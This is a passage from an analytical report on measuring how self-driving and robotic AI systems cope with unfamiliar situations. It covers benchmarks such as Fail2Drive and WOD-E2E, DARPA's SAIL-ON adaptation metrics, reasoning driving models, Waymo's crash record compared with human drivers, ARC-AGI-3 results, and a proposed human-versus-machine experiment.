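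Pairing each familiar route with an unfamiliar one makes the estimate of the drop in success rate more precise. Suppose a model succeeds on 79 of 100 familiar routes and 55 of their unfamiliar partners. If the tester ignores the pairing, the 24-point drop has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Suppose the tester then compares the results within each pair. In 29 pairs the model succeeded only on the familiar route, in 5 it succeeded only on the unfamiliar one, and in 66 the result was the same on both. The margin shrinks to about 10 points, because difficulties common to both routes in a pair no longer add to the uncertainty.

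A summary of SimLingo's results using all four measures might give 55% success on unfamiliar routes, with an interval of roughly 45% to 64%, a gap of 31%, and a collision in 87% of runs with people walking in the lane. An authority could reject the model on that collision rate alone.

### Rare events from real roads

Testers can avoid CARLA's unrealistic graphics by using recordings of real driving. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo present 4,021 recorded 20-second segments of rare situations. To study their selection process, they started with 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters looked for situations such as debris, cyclists losing control, and people in uniform directing traffic, and kept 0.1% of the miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the original miles.

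A recording can't show what would have happened if the car had driven differently, so Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to judge possible paths. For each segment, the raters chose three five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. They took off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path had to be acceptable. A model then proposes its own path and receives

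s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where s is the score of a rated path and m is the model's distance from it as a multiple of the permitted distance. At higher speeds, the model may be up to 1 metre to the side after three seconds. If it is 1.2 metres from a path that scored 10, it receives 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The calculation uses whichever rated path gives the best result and averages the scores after three and five seconds.

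Having raters score a system's response is fairer than measuring its distance from the recorded driver's path, because there is often more than one good response. WayNet, a model submitted to Waymo's public ranking, was among the closest to the recorded paths but did worse than most on the raters' scale.

Of the six models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, the best, Poutine, scored 7.99 and the lowest scored 7.54. These averages can hide serious failures because even the most dangerous path scores at least 4. In one example, all the rated paths turned left and the model turned right, which earned it a 4. A model that scored 8.4 in nine segments out of ten and made a similar error in the tenth, scoring 4, would average 7.96.

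The benchmark is also open-loop. Its segments are not paired with familiar ones, so it gives an absolute score but doesn't measure the gap between performance in familiar and unfamiliar situations. About half of the segments are for training, and the test segments come from the same categories, although some come from cities that appear only in the test set. A good result is therefore evidence that a system can handle rare situations of the kinds found in the training data.

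### Robots in unfamiliar places

Evidence about robots is more limited. The best physical example here is again the small-scale car from the 2025 experiments, whose end-to-end network passed in simulation but failed in an unfamiliar room. The car's three real runs are enough to show a serious problem, but too few to measure a performance gap.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* proposes "failure-boundary profiles" for driving systems and navigating robots. Testers vary the conditions of a test, such as the time available to cross a stream of oncoming traffic, to find where an agent starts to fail. A warehouse robot might get stuck in a doorway only when a stack of boxes leaves less than 90 centimetres of space. If the limit for rolled-up carpets were 130 centimetres, the 40-centimetre difference would measure how poorly the robot generalises from boxes to carpets. An engineer can use that figure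 more directly than a percentage, because it shows how much extra room the robot needs.

### Adapting after something changes

The tests so far have measured how a system copes with something new straight away, but a system that fails at first might still learn to cope. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to measure this kind of learning. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents and six other teams designed the tests. A "firewall" between the two groups kept the novelties secret, so the agent builders couldn't prepare for them. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition.

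An agent first trains on the normal version of a task. A trial then begins with normal examples and, at a point the agent doesn't know, switches to changed ones for the rest of the trial. *NovPhy* (2023), a test based on Angry Birds, applies eight kinds of change to five physical tasks. One change reverses gravity, so a ball rolls up a ramp instead of down. Every changed task is solvable, but the old solution no longer works.

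The programme measured detection and performance separately. An agent detects a change correctly if it raises no alarm before the change and at least one afterwards. The testers also record how many examples it needs and how often it raises a false alarm. To measure performance, they compare the agent with a good baseline agent that has no special means of adapting:

reaction = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

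improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before a change and 40% afterwards, and the adaptive agent wins 60% afterwards. The agent's reaction score is 60/80 = 0.75, because it wins three-quarters as many games as the baseline did before the change. Its improvement score is 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean it did no better than the baseline after the change. The improvement score is misleading on its own, because an agent that wins 6% of games when the baseline wins 4% also scores 0.6.

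The testers calculate improvement over all the examples after the change, and again over the first and last tenths, because how quickly an agent adapts matters as well as its final performance. Suppose two agents face 40 changed tasks, and each fails every task until it adapts, then passes 80%. If one adapts after 5 tasks and the other after 35, their final performance is the same, but their average pass rates over the 40 tasks are 70% and 10%. *NovPhy* reports both the final and the average pass rate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds a measure of performance after a single attempt and a measure of how much performance an agent loses before it adapts at all, which it calls resilience.

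SAIL-ON also found that an agent can cope with a change without noticing it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on an agent that won 76% of its Monopoly games against three opponents under the normal rules. With the hardest changes in how the game represented things, it detected the novelty in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. With the hardest new classes of thing in the game, it detected the novelty in 48% of trials but won only 29% of games, hardly better than the 25% expected of four equal players. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude that performance doesn't directly depend on accurate detection, and that being able to describe a novelty did little to help agents adapt to it.

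These measures need care when applied to vehicles. A Monopoly agent can lose ten games while it learns, but a car may get only one chance to handle a pole under a marquee, so the first attempt matters most. Holder and colleagues distinguish this kind of adaptation from that of self-driving fleets, whose developers collect data, retrain the software and send out an update. The new UN rules assume that the software does not keep learning in the vehicle. For a robotaxi company, the useful measure would be how many times its fleet encounters a situation between the first failure and a fix that works. Waymo still had no working fix for closed freeway lanes in November, seven months after the first failures.

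### Reasoning models

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Their developers hope that general knowledge will help the models handle events missing from the driving data. On present evidence, the best of these models do better in rare situations than older ones, but there is little sign that the written reasoning causes the improvement or narrows the generalisation gap.

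Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, collected 1,000 recordings of rare situations on real roads, including accidents, road closures and bad weather, and tested models on the part they had set aside for testing. On their scale, 10 means driving like an expert, 7 the wrong speed, 4 a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 a crash. NVIDIA's reasoning models Alpamayo 2 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 5.1 and 4.7, compared with 3.5 for the best model without reasoning. But AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored only 3.1, and the models also differ in size, age and training data.

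To isolate the effect of the reasoning, the researchers removed it or hid it from the part of the model that plans the path. This changed scores by −0.06 to +0.16, which is close to random variation. When they made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the planned paths got only moderately worse. The benefit may come from what the models learned in training, but the reasoning they produce while driving contributes very little.

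For eight of the ten driving models that Wagner and colleagues studied, a simple program that carried out the actions described in the model's text scored higher than the model's own path. Reasoning could therefore help more if the models' paths followed it. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which were the best planners and whose own paths scored higher than the program's. All of these tests were open-loop, and the scores correlate only moderately with closed-loop results (r = 0.59).

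Ling and colleagues compared SimLingo's closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive with and without text generation. Generating text improved its driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide, moment by moment, whether SimLingo should generate text or go straight to an action. SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 67% to 76%, with text generated at only about a fifth of moments. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose from 55% to 59%, but the score on familiar routes also rose, so the gap between the two barely changed, from 30.6% to 29.8%.

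*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used another closed-loop test to compare a reasoning model's driving in 24 reconstructed scenes with and without a stationary vehicle in its path. Adding the vehicle raised front collisions from about one run in four to four in five, an increase of 54 points with an interval of 33 to 75. A separate open-loop test suggests that novelty wasn't the main problem. The model's planned path touched the obstacle in 58% of scenes at sites it had trained on and 65% at new ones. By the gap formula, its success rate fell by about 16%, which looks modest only because the model was already failing in most of the familiar scenes.

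*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports similarly poor closed-loop results in rare situations, with collision rates of 58.8% for Alpamayo R1 and 61.1% for Alpamayo 1.5. Those percentages would fit 10 collisions in 17 scenes and 11 in 18. If the samples were that small, the true rate for Alpamayo R1 could be anywhere from about 36% to 78%, and the two models couldn't be ranked.

Training a general model to drive can also damage the broad knowledge that made it attractive. In *CoLT-Drive*, extra training on ordinary driving raised a small model's accuracy on familiar questions from 12% to 58%, but lowered its accuracy on rare situations from 50% to 32%. A method designed to preserve the earlier knowledge raised accuracy on rare situations to 61% and kept accuracy on familiar questions at 53%. This is encouraging, but the model was answering questions about scenes, which is much easier than driving through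 them.

The most promising result on Fail2Drive comes from adding a supervisor, *AutoAgent0*, to an existing driving system. The supervisor nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but sometimes left the car stuck. It ran on all 200 routes. *AutoAgent0* combines language models with fixed checks, such as whether a pedestrian will enter the car's path within three seconds, so the improvement can't be credited to the language models' reasoning alone. Testing it on the same matched pairs with the language models switched on and off would show how much each part contributes.

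Speed is a further obstacle. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved conflict between slow deliberation and the need to control a vehicle within milliseconds. In Ling and colleagues' tests, SimLingo took 1.4 seconds per decision when it generated text every time, and an average of 0.55 seconds when it generated text only if the small network triggered it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds and 8 metres in 0.55 seconds. The simulator paused for each decision, so these delays did not affect the scores.

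## How people and machines compare on unfamiliar situations

Tests of generalisation compare a machine's performance in familiar situations with its performance in new ones. An authority deciding whether the shuttle may replace a bus also needs to know how it compares with the current bus driver. People often confuse three questions: which crashes less overall, which responds better in the same emergency, and which copes better with something new. The answers can differ, since a driver with excellent judgement may still have a poor record from looking at a phone. A careful driver may also go forty years without a crash and then freeze when faced with something new, such as a marquee in the road.

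### Waymo's crash record

The best-documented record is Waymo's. In September 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driving seat. Waymo publishes the reductions, from which the approximate counts follow:

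| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If such crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the interval is about 79% to 85%. Neither interval accounts for errors in the human crash figures.

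The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters, since the benchmark for injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles driven would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

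Other measures give similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study mentioned earlier found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the Austin result may depend on which crashes are counted.

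*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison based on insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance, so old cars in the human fleet explain little of the difference.

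This record comes from one company, so it is weak evidence about automated driving in general. In *TeraSim* (2025), Autoware's planner crashed about once per 240 simulated miles, although it received the true positions of all objects. The researchers put the average human driver at one crash per 540,000 miles, more than 2,000 times as far. The planner drove in a simulator and the people drove on real roads, so they faced different hazards, but simulation error alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

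### Deaths, roads and reporting

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to show a significant difference. At the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, two or three deaths would be expected over its mileage. The company says that it counts deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category, and that its cars do not speed, drink or look at phones. Both points are reasonable, but they don't rule out that its cars could have a rare kind of fatal crash that human drivers hardly ever have.

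Analysts also object that the cars keep to mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Weighting the benchmark by location addresses much of this objection, but human crash rates are also higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Leaving out freeways makes the comparison fairer for city driving, but it also excludes the roads where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

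Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. But the automated data are more complete on injury crashes. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, whereas people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

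The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo takes it from police reports, and a case stays "unknown" if the company can't obtain the report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Robotaxis drive empty part of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes that set them off was 95% below the benchmark. It is harder to account for the mixing of many software versions in the data, because an average over 271 million miles can be good even if it includes a bad month after a faulty update.

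### A low total can hide a weakness

Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle the challenging situations that people handle in a lifetime of driving. Its examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. These situations are dangerous but familiar, and good performance in them can keep the crash rate low even if the cars perform poorly in unfamiliar ones.

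Suppose 1% of driving is unfamiliar, and people run the same risk per mile in it as in the rest. A machine is ten times safer than people on the familiar 99% and five times more dangerous on the remaining 1%. Its total, relative to the human rate, is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.149

or about 15%. The machine has 85% fewer crashes than people, even though every unfamiliar mile is five times as dangerous with it as with a human driver.

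People are probably at greater risk in unfamiliar situations, and that changes the answer. Let w be the share of human crashes that happen in unfamiliar situations, a the machine's relative risk in familiar ones and b its relative risk in unfamiliar ones. Its total is then

R = (1 − w)a + wb

Since a cannot be less than zero, b cannot exceed R/w. Waymo's record therefore sets a limit on how badly its cars can do in unfamiliar situations:

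| Share of human crashes in unfamiliar situations | Highest possible relative risk of a serious crash (R = 5%) | Highest possible relative risk of an injury crash (R = 18%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 times the human risk | 179 times |
| 1% | 5.2 times | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.5 times | 1.8 times |

If a tenth of people's serious crashes happened in unfamiliar situations, Waymo's cars would have to be safer than people in those situations too, but if the share were one in a thousand, they could be up to fifty times worse. Police reports do not normally record whether a driver had met the situation before, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the true share. The table's figures also assume that the 5% estimate is exact, and they apply only to the roads and conditions in the comparison.

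### Crashes matched by condition

Comparing crashes that happened in similar circumstances can show differences that an overall total doesn't. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles in a matched case-control study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Crashes of automated vehicles were less likely than crashes of human-driven vehicles in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning.

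A study that counts crashes but not miles driven cannot show that automated cars drive badly at dusk, although news reports read this one that way. Suppose automation cuts crashes by 90% in daylight and by 48% at dusk. For every 100 human crashes in each condition, the machines would have 10 in daylight and 52 at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk would then be 5.2 times as high for the machines, even though they are safer than human drivers at both times.

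Waymo's cars also had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than the human benchmark, even though these crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and only a sixth of the human total. Their share is larger because other kinds of crash fell much further, not because the cars are worse at avoiding rear-end crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) continues this line of work with tighter definitions. It includes only driverless operation between 2021 and 2024 and separates turns across oncoming traffic from other turns. It compares the mix of crash types and notes that this does not measure crash rates. Studies that include mileage can measure them. Kusano and colleagues found that the rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles was 80% lower than for human drivers, close to the 82% found after about 270 million miles. They later split the record into 11 types of crash.

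Neither approach separates novelty from difficulty. A left turn at dusk may be difficult for a machine without being new to it, since dusk comes every day.

### An attentive driver in the same emergency

Researchers can compare responses to the same emergency by reconstructing a crash and putting a different driver in one of the vehicles. Waymo did this in simulation with fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. This is weak evidence of skill in emergencies, because a car can avoid many such crashes by keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights. When the system replaced the other driver, who had to respond to somebody else's mistake, it avoided 82% of the collisions.

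The human driver who died or killed somebody in the original crash is a low standard, so Waymo also uses a model called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking in the right direction when a conflict begins. The model predicts when this driver would start to respond and how hard they would brake or steer. Few people drive like this all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver. It can't replace the average in crash statistics, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

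In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported that NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, would have prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The Waymo system would have prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The collision percentages would fit 10 and 12 collisions out of 16, a difference of only two. The results are good evidence that the system matches an attentive person in this kind of emergency, but weak evidence that it is better. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, on crashes between ordinary vehicles.

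Like NIEON, the UN and Japanese models that Xiao and colleagues used are reference drivers. The large differences between them show how much the comparison depends on when the imaginary driver reacts.

### How surprise delays a response

People react faster to what they expect. In a widely used review from 2000, Green put the typical time before braking at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for a driver who knows that a signal is coming. The time rose to about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and to about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly entered the driver's path. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

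A single number for surprise is too crude, however, because many emergencies develop gradually. Engström and colleagues, also at Waymo, built the response model behind NIEON around changes in what a driver believes. An analyst marks when the first evidence against the driver's expectation appears and when the danger becomes unmistakable. In recorded traffic conflicts, people responded later when more time passed between the two.

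Bayes' rule suggests why drivers react later to events they don't expect. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 1% chance that an oncoming car will turn across the road, and brakes once that chance exceeds 90%. Suppose also that each half second of watching the car multiplies the driver's odds of a turn by eight. The odds start at 1 to 99 and pass 9 to 1 after four steps, or two seconds. If the oncoming car is signalling and the driver starts at 20%, the odds pass 9 to 1 after two steps, so the driver brakes a second earlier.

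A surprise-based model works well for an event that the driver considers unlikely but possible, so it can set a fair standard for a sudden cut-in. It can't do so for something that nobody has met, such as a marquee on the road. The driver may have no expectation to revise, and has to work out what the thing is before deciding whether to brake. The analyst also has to judge when the danger became unmistakable, which is hard when the canvas may or may not hide a pole.

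A machine has an advantage when a situation demands a fast reaction, because its sensors cover all directions and it doesn't need to move a foot to the brake. But some designs are slow, such as SimLingo, which takes 1.4 seconds per decision. In front of the marquee, even a slow driver may have plenty of time, so the outcome depends on understanding the situation.

### People and machines facing something new

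Human drivers and robotaxis sometimes face similar situations on the road. Hogan stayed behind the police in an unfamiliar traffic break, while a Waymo car in another one tried to pass them. But in Austin, five human drivers passed the same school bus that a Waymo car passed. Anecdotes like these can't show whether people or machines handle unfamiliar situations better, because people report robotaxis' failures much more often than their successes, and rarely report ordinary drivers who coped.

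In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues gave 90 people and a range of neural networks the same distorted or restyled images. The best networks outscored the people on most of the 17 sets of images, but the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. The networks and the people also tended to get different images wrong. Similarly, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study with more than 1,700 human attempts at abstract puzzles, in which the puzzles that people found hard were not the ones that AI systems found hard.

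The kinds of failure matter for approval, as well as the rate. A robotaxi could fail as often as people do in unfamiliar situations, yet fail in cases that a child would understand. Other road users would not expect those failures, so they would be less ready to avoid the car.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, tests more directly how people and machines cope with a task they have never met. A player sees a coloured grid of 64 by 64 cells and a few available actions, but is not told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes how the designers also checked the games against one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

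The machine's score on each level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions a successful human player typically needs and *a* is the number the machine needs. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

At the launch in March, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize now lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores this high seem to depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores without the adapter as 81.2% for Claude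 Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with an older model. The common set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move.

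ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any game they played. All ten people who tried one of the 25 public games solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. Across the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The private games used for official scores are harder.

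The baseline h comes only from players who finished the level. momom2, a forum commentator, calls the original contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to produce a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, because a typical player would not have scored 100% either. But the same choice makes the recent scores more impressive, because a model that scores 100% matches the people who succeeded. R&D World reports that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average.

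These results show that machines can cope with some situations outside their training. The games were private, and their designers deliberately made them different from the public examples. But developers had eight months to prepare models for the general format, so the games were probably more familiar to the models in November than in March.

The games are still only indirect evidence about the shuttle. Unlike in driving, nothing changes until the player acts, thinking doesn't count as an action, and many games have an undo button. A player can also learn what a strange object does by bumping into it, but the shuttle must not do that with a marquee. The game grid shows every object clearly, so the models don't have to recognise canvas through rain.

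Finally, the models that played the games are very large and run in data centres. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The driving models in Fail2Drive, whose success rate fell by over a fifth on unfamiliar routes, are much smaller and have to keep up with traffic. The game results therefore don't show that driving systems share the larger models' ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

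### Common sense, attention and shared mistakes

People can use what they have learned outside driving to handle an unfamiliar situation on the road. For example, someone who has put up a tent and sees canvas on the road knows that it usually comes with poles and that people may be chasing it. Drivers can also read a worried face, get out and look, or ask a bystander. General models have gained much of this knowledge from text and video, but the experiments with reasoning models suggest that driving systems don't yet use it well.

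Common sense helps only a driver who is paying attention. Drunk, tired and distracted people also meet unfamiliar hazards, and even attentive drivers may brake too late or swerve into the next lane in a panic. If a driver would handle 95% of unfamiliar hazards well when attentive and 50% when distracted, and is distracted 10% of the time, the overall figure is 90.5%. A machine that always handles 92% well would be better than this driver on average but worse than the same driver when attentive. The comparison with NIEON uses the attentive driver as its benchmark, while crash statistics reflect average driving, including the distracted periods.

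A fleet also gathers more experience than any one driver and can share it more widely. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles equal about 335 such lifetimes, so the fleet has probably met an event that happens once in ten lifetimes more than 30 times. The company can use one car's experience to improve every car, while a person's experience mostly improves only that person's driving.

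The same connection spreads mistakes. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and meets a certain hazard once per 100,000 miles, or 40 times a week. All the cars share a fault that makes them fail every time, so the fleet has 320 failures before engineers fix it eight weeks later. Human drivers covering the same distance fail one time in ten, so they have four failures a week and continue at that rate. The fleet's total falls below the human total only after 80 weeks. If the fix takes 30 weeks, roughly as long as Waymo has spent on the problem of closed freeway lanes, the fleet has 1,200 failures and its total stays above the human total for almost six years.

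A company can shorten the bad period by withdrawing its cars from the roads where the hazard occurs, which nobody can do with human drivers. Fleet learning works best for hazards that recur often and engineers understand quickly. It does little for hazards that each appear once, as in the heavy-tailed Fleet B, unless a fix for one also covers many others. On the first encounter, which may be the only one, the car has to rely on what it has already learned, as a person does.

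### An experiment that would compare them directly

A direct comparison would test people and machines on the same hazards, which would be new to both. Each new hazard could be paired with a matching familiar one. An independent team could write the pairs in secret and check that they are realistic and solvable.

The comparison requires hazards that are new to both the person and the machine. After the drive, the testers would ask each person whether they had ever seen a similar hazard, and the company would search its training data and test catalogue for one. The analysis would then separate hazards new to both from those new only to the machine or only to the person.

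The main difficulty is that a participant who has met one strange object will look out for the next. Each person should therefore meet only one staged event, after perhaps half an hour of ordinary driving, with half the participants getting the familiar version and half the unfamiliar one. A machine can drive every version if its memory is reset between runs.

This makes the experiment large. Suppose about 15% of runs end in harm, and the testers want to detect whether novelty raises the machine's rate of harm by 10 percentage points more, or less, than it raises people's. With 400 pairs of hazards and one person for each version, they would need 800 people and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Using 100 pairs with four people per version would be easier to organise but less precise. If the machine does the same thing every time it meets a given hazard,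 repeated runs add almost no information, and the margin of error grows from about 7 points to at least 11. ARC Prize tested 458 people at about $130 each. At that rate, 800 participants would be affordable at around $104,000, but building 400 good pairs would cost much more.

People and machines should control the same simulated vehicle and choose their own speed, because slowing down early is part of handling an unfamiliar situation well. The simulated sensor data must be realistic enough that the machine doesn't fail because of the graphics. Repeating a few dozen pairs on a test track, with soft objects, would show whether the simulated results hold. The testers should run the machine with and without a remote assistant, since the company may regard that person as part of the system.

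Testers would record collisions and impact speeds, the time from when the hazard became visible to the first response, and whether the vehicle ended up blocking the road. Raters would judge the rest without knowing whether a person or a machine was driving. Testers could measure learning in a later run with a variant of the same hazard, as the SAIL-ON testers did after each change.

Participants who know that researchers are watching will be more attentive than usual. Their performance would therefore be close to NIEON's, and testers would need separate data on distraction to estimate how ordinary drivers would do.

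A machine could be safer than people in unfamiliar situations and still be more affected by the unfamiliarity. If people caused harm in 5% of familiar runs and 15% of unfamiliar ones, and the machine in 1% and 12%, the machine would be safer in both. But novelty would have tripled the risk for people and multiplied it by twelve for the machine. An authority choosing between the shuttle and the bus driver should compare the harm rates in unfamiliar runs, 12% and 15%, while the shuttle's engineers should worry about the twelvefold increase.

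Researchers could start a cheaper comparison of human drivers and robotaxis now, using recordings that robotaxi companies already have. When a robotaxi meets something strange, its cameras usually film how several human drivers deal with it. The researchers would have to choose scenes by what was on the road, not by how the robotaxi behaved, and leave out drivers who merely followed the car in front. They could not control the speed or position of each vehicle, but the hazards and the drivers' surprise would be real.
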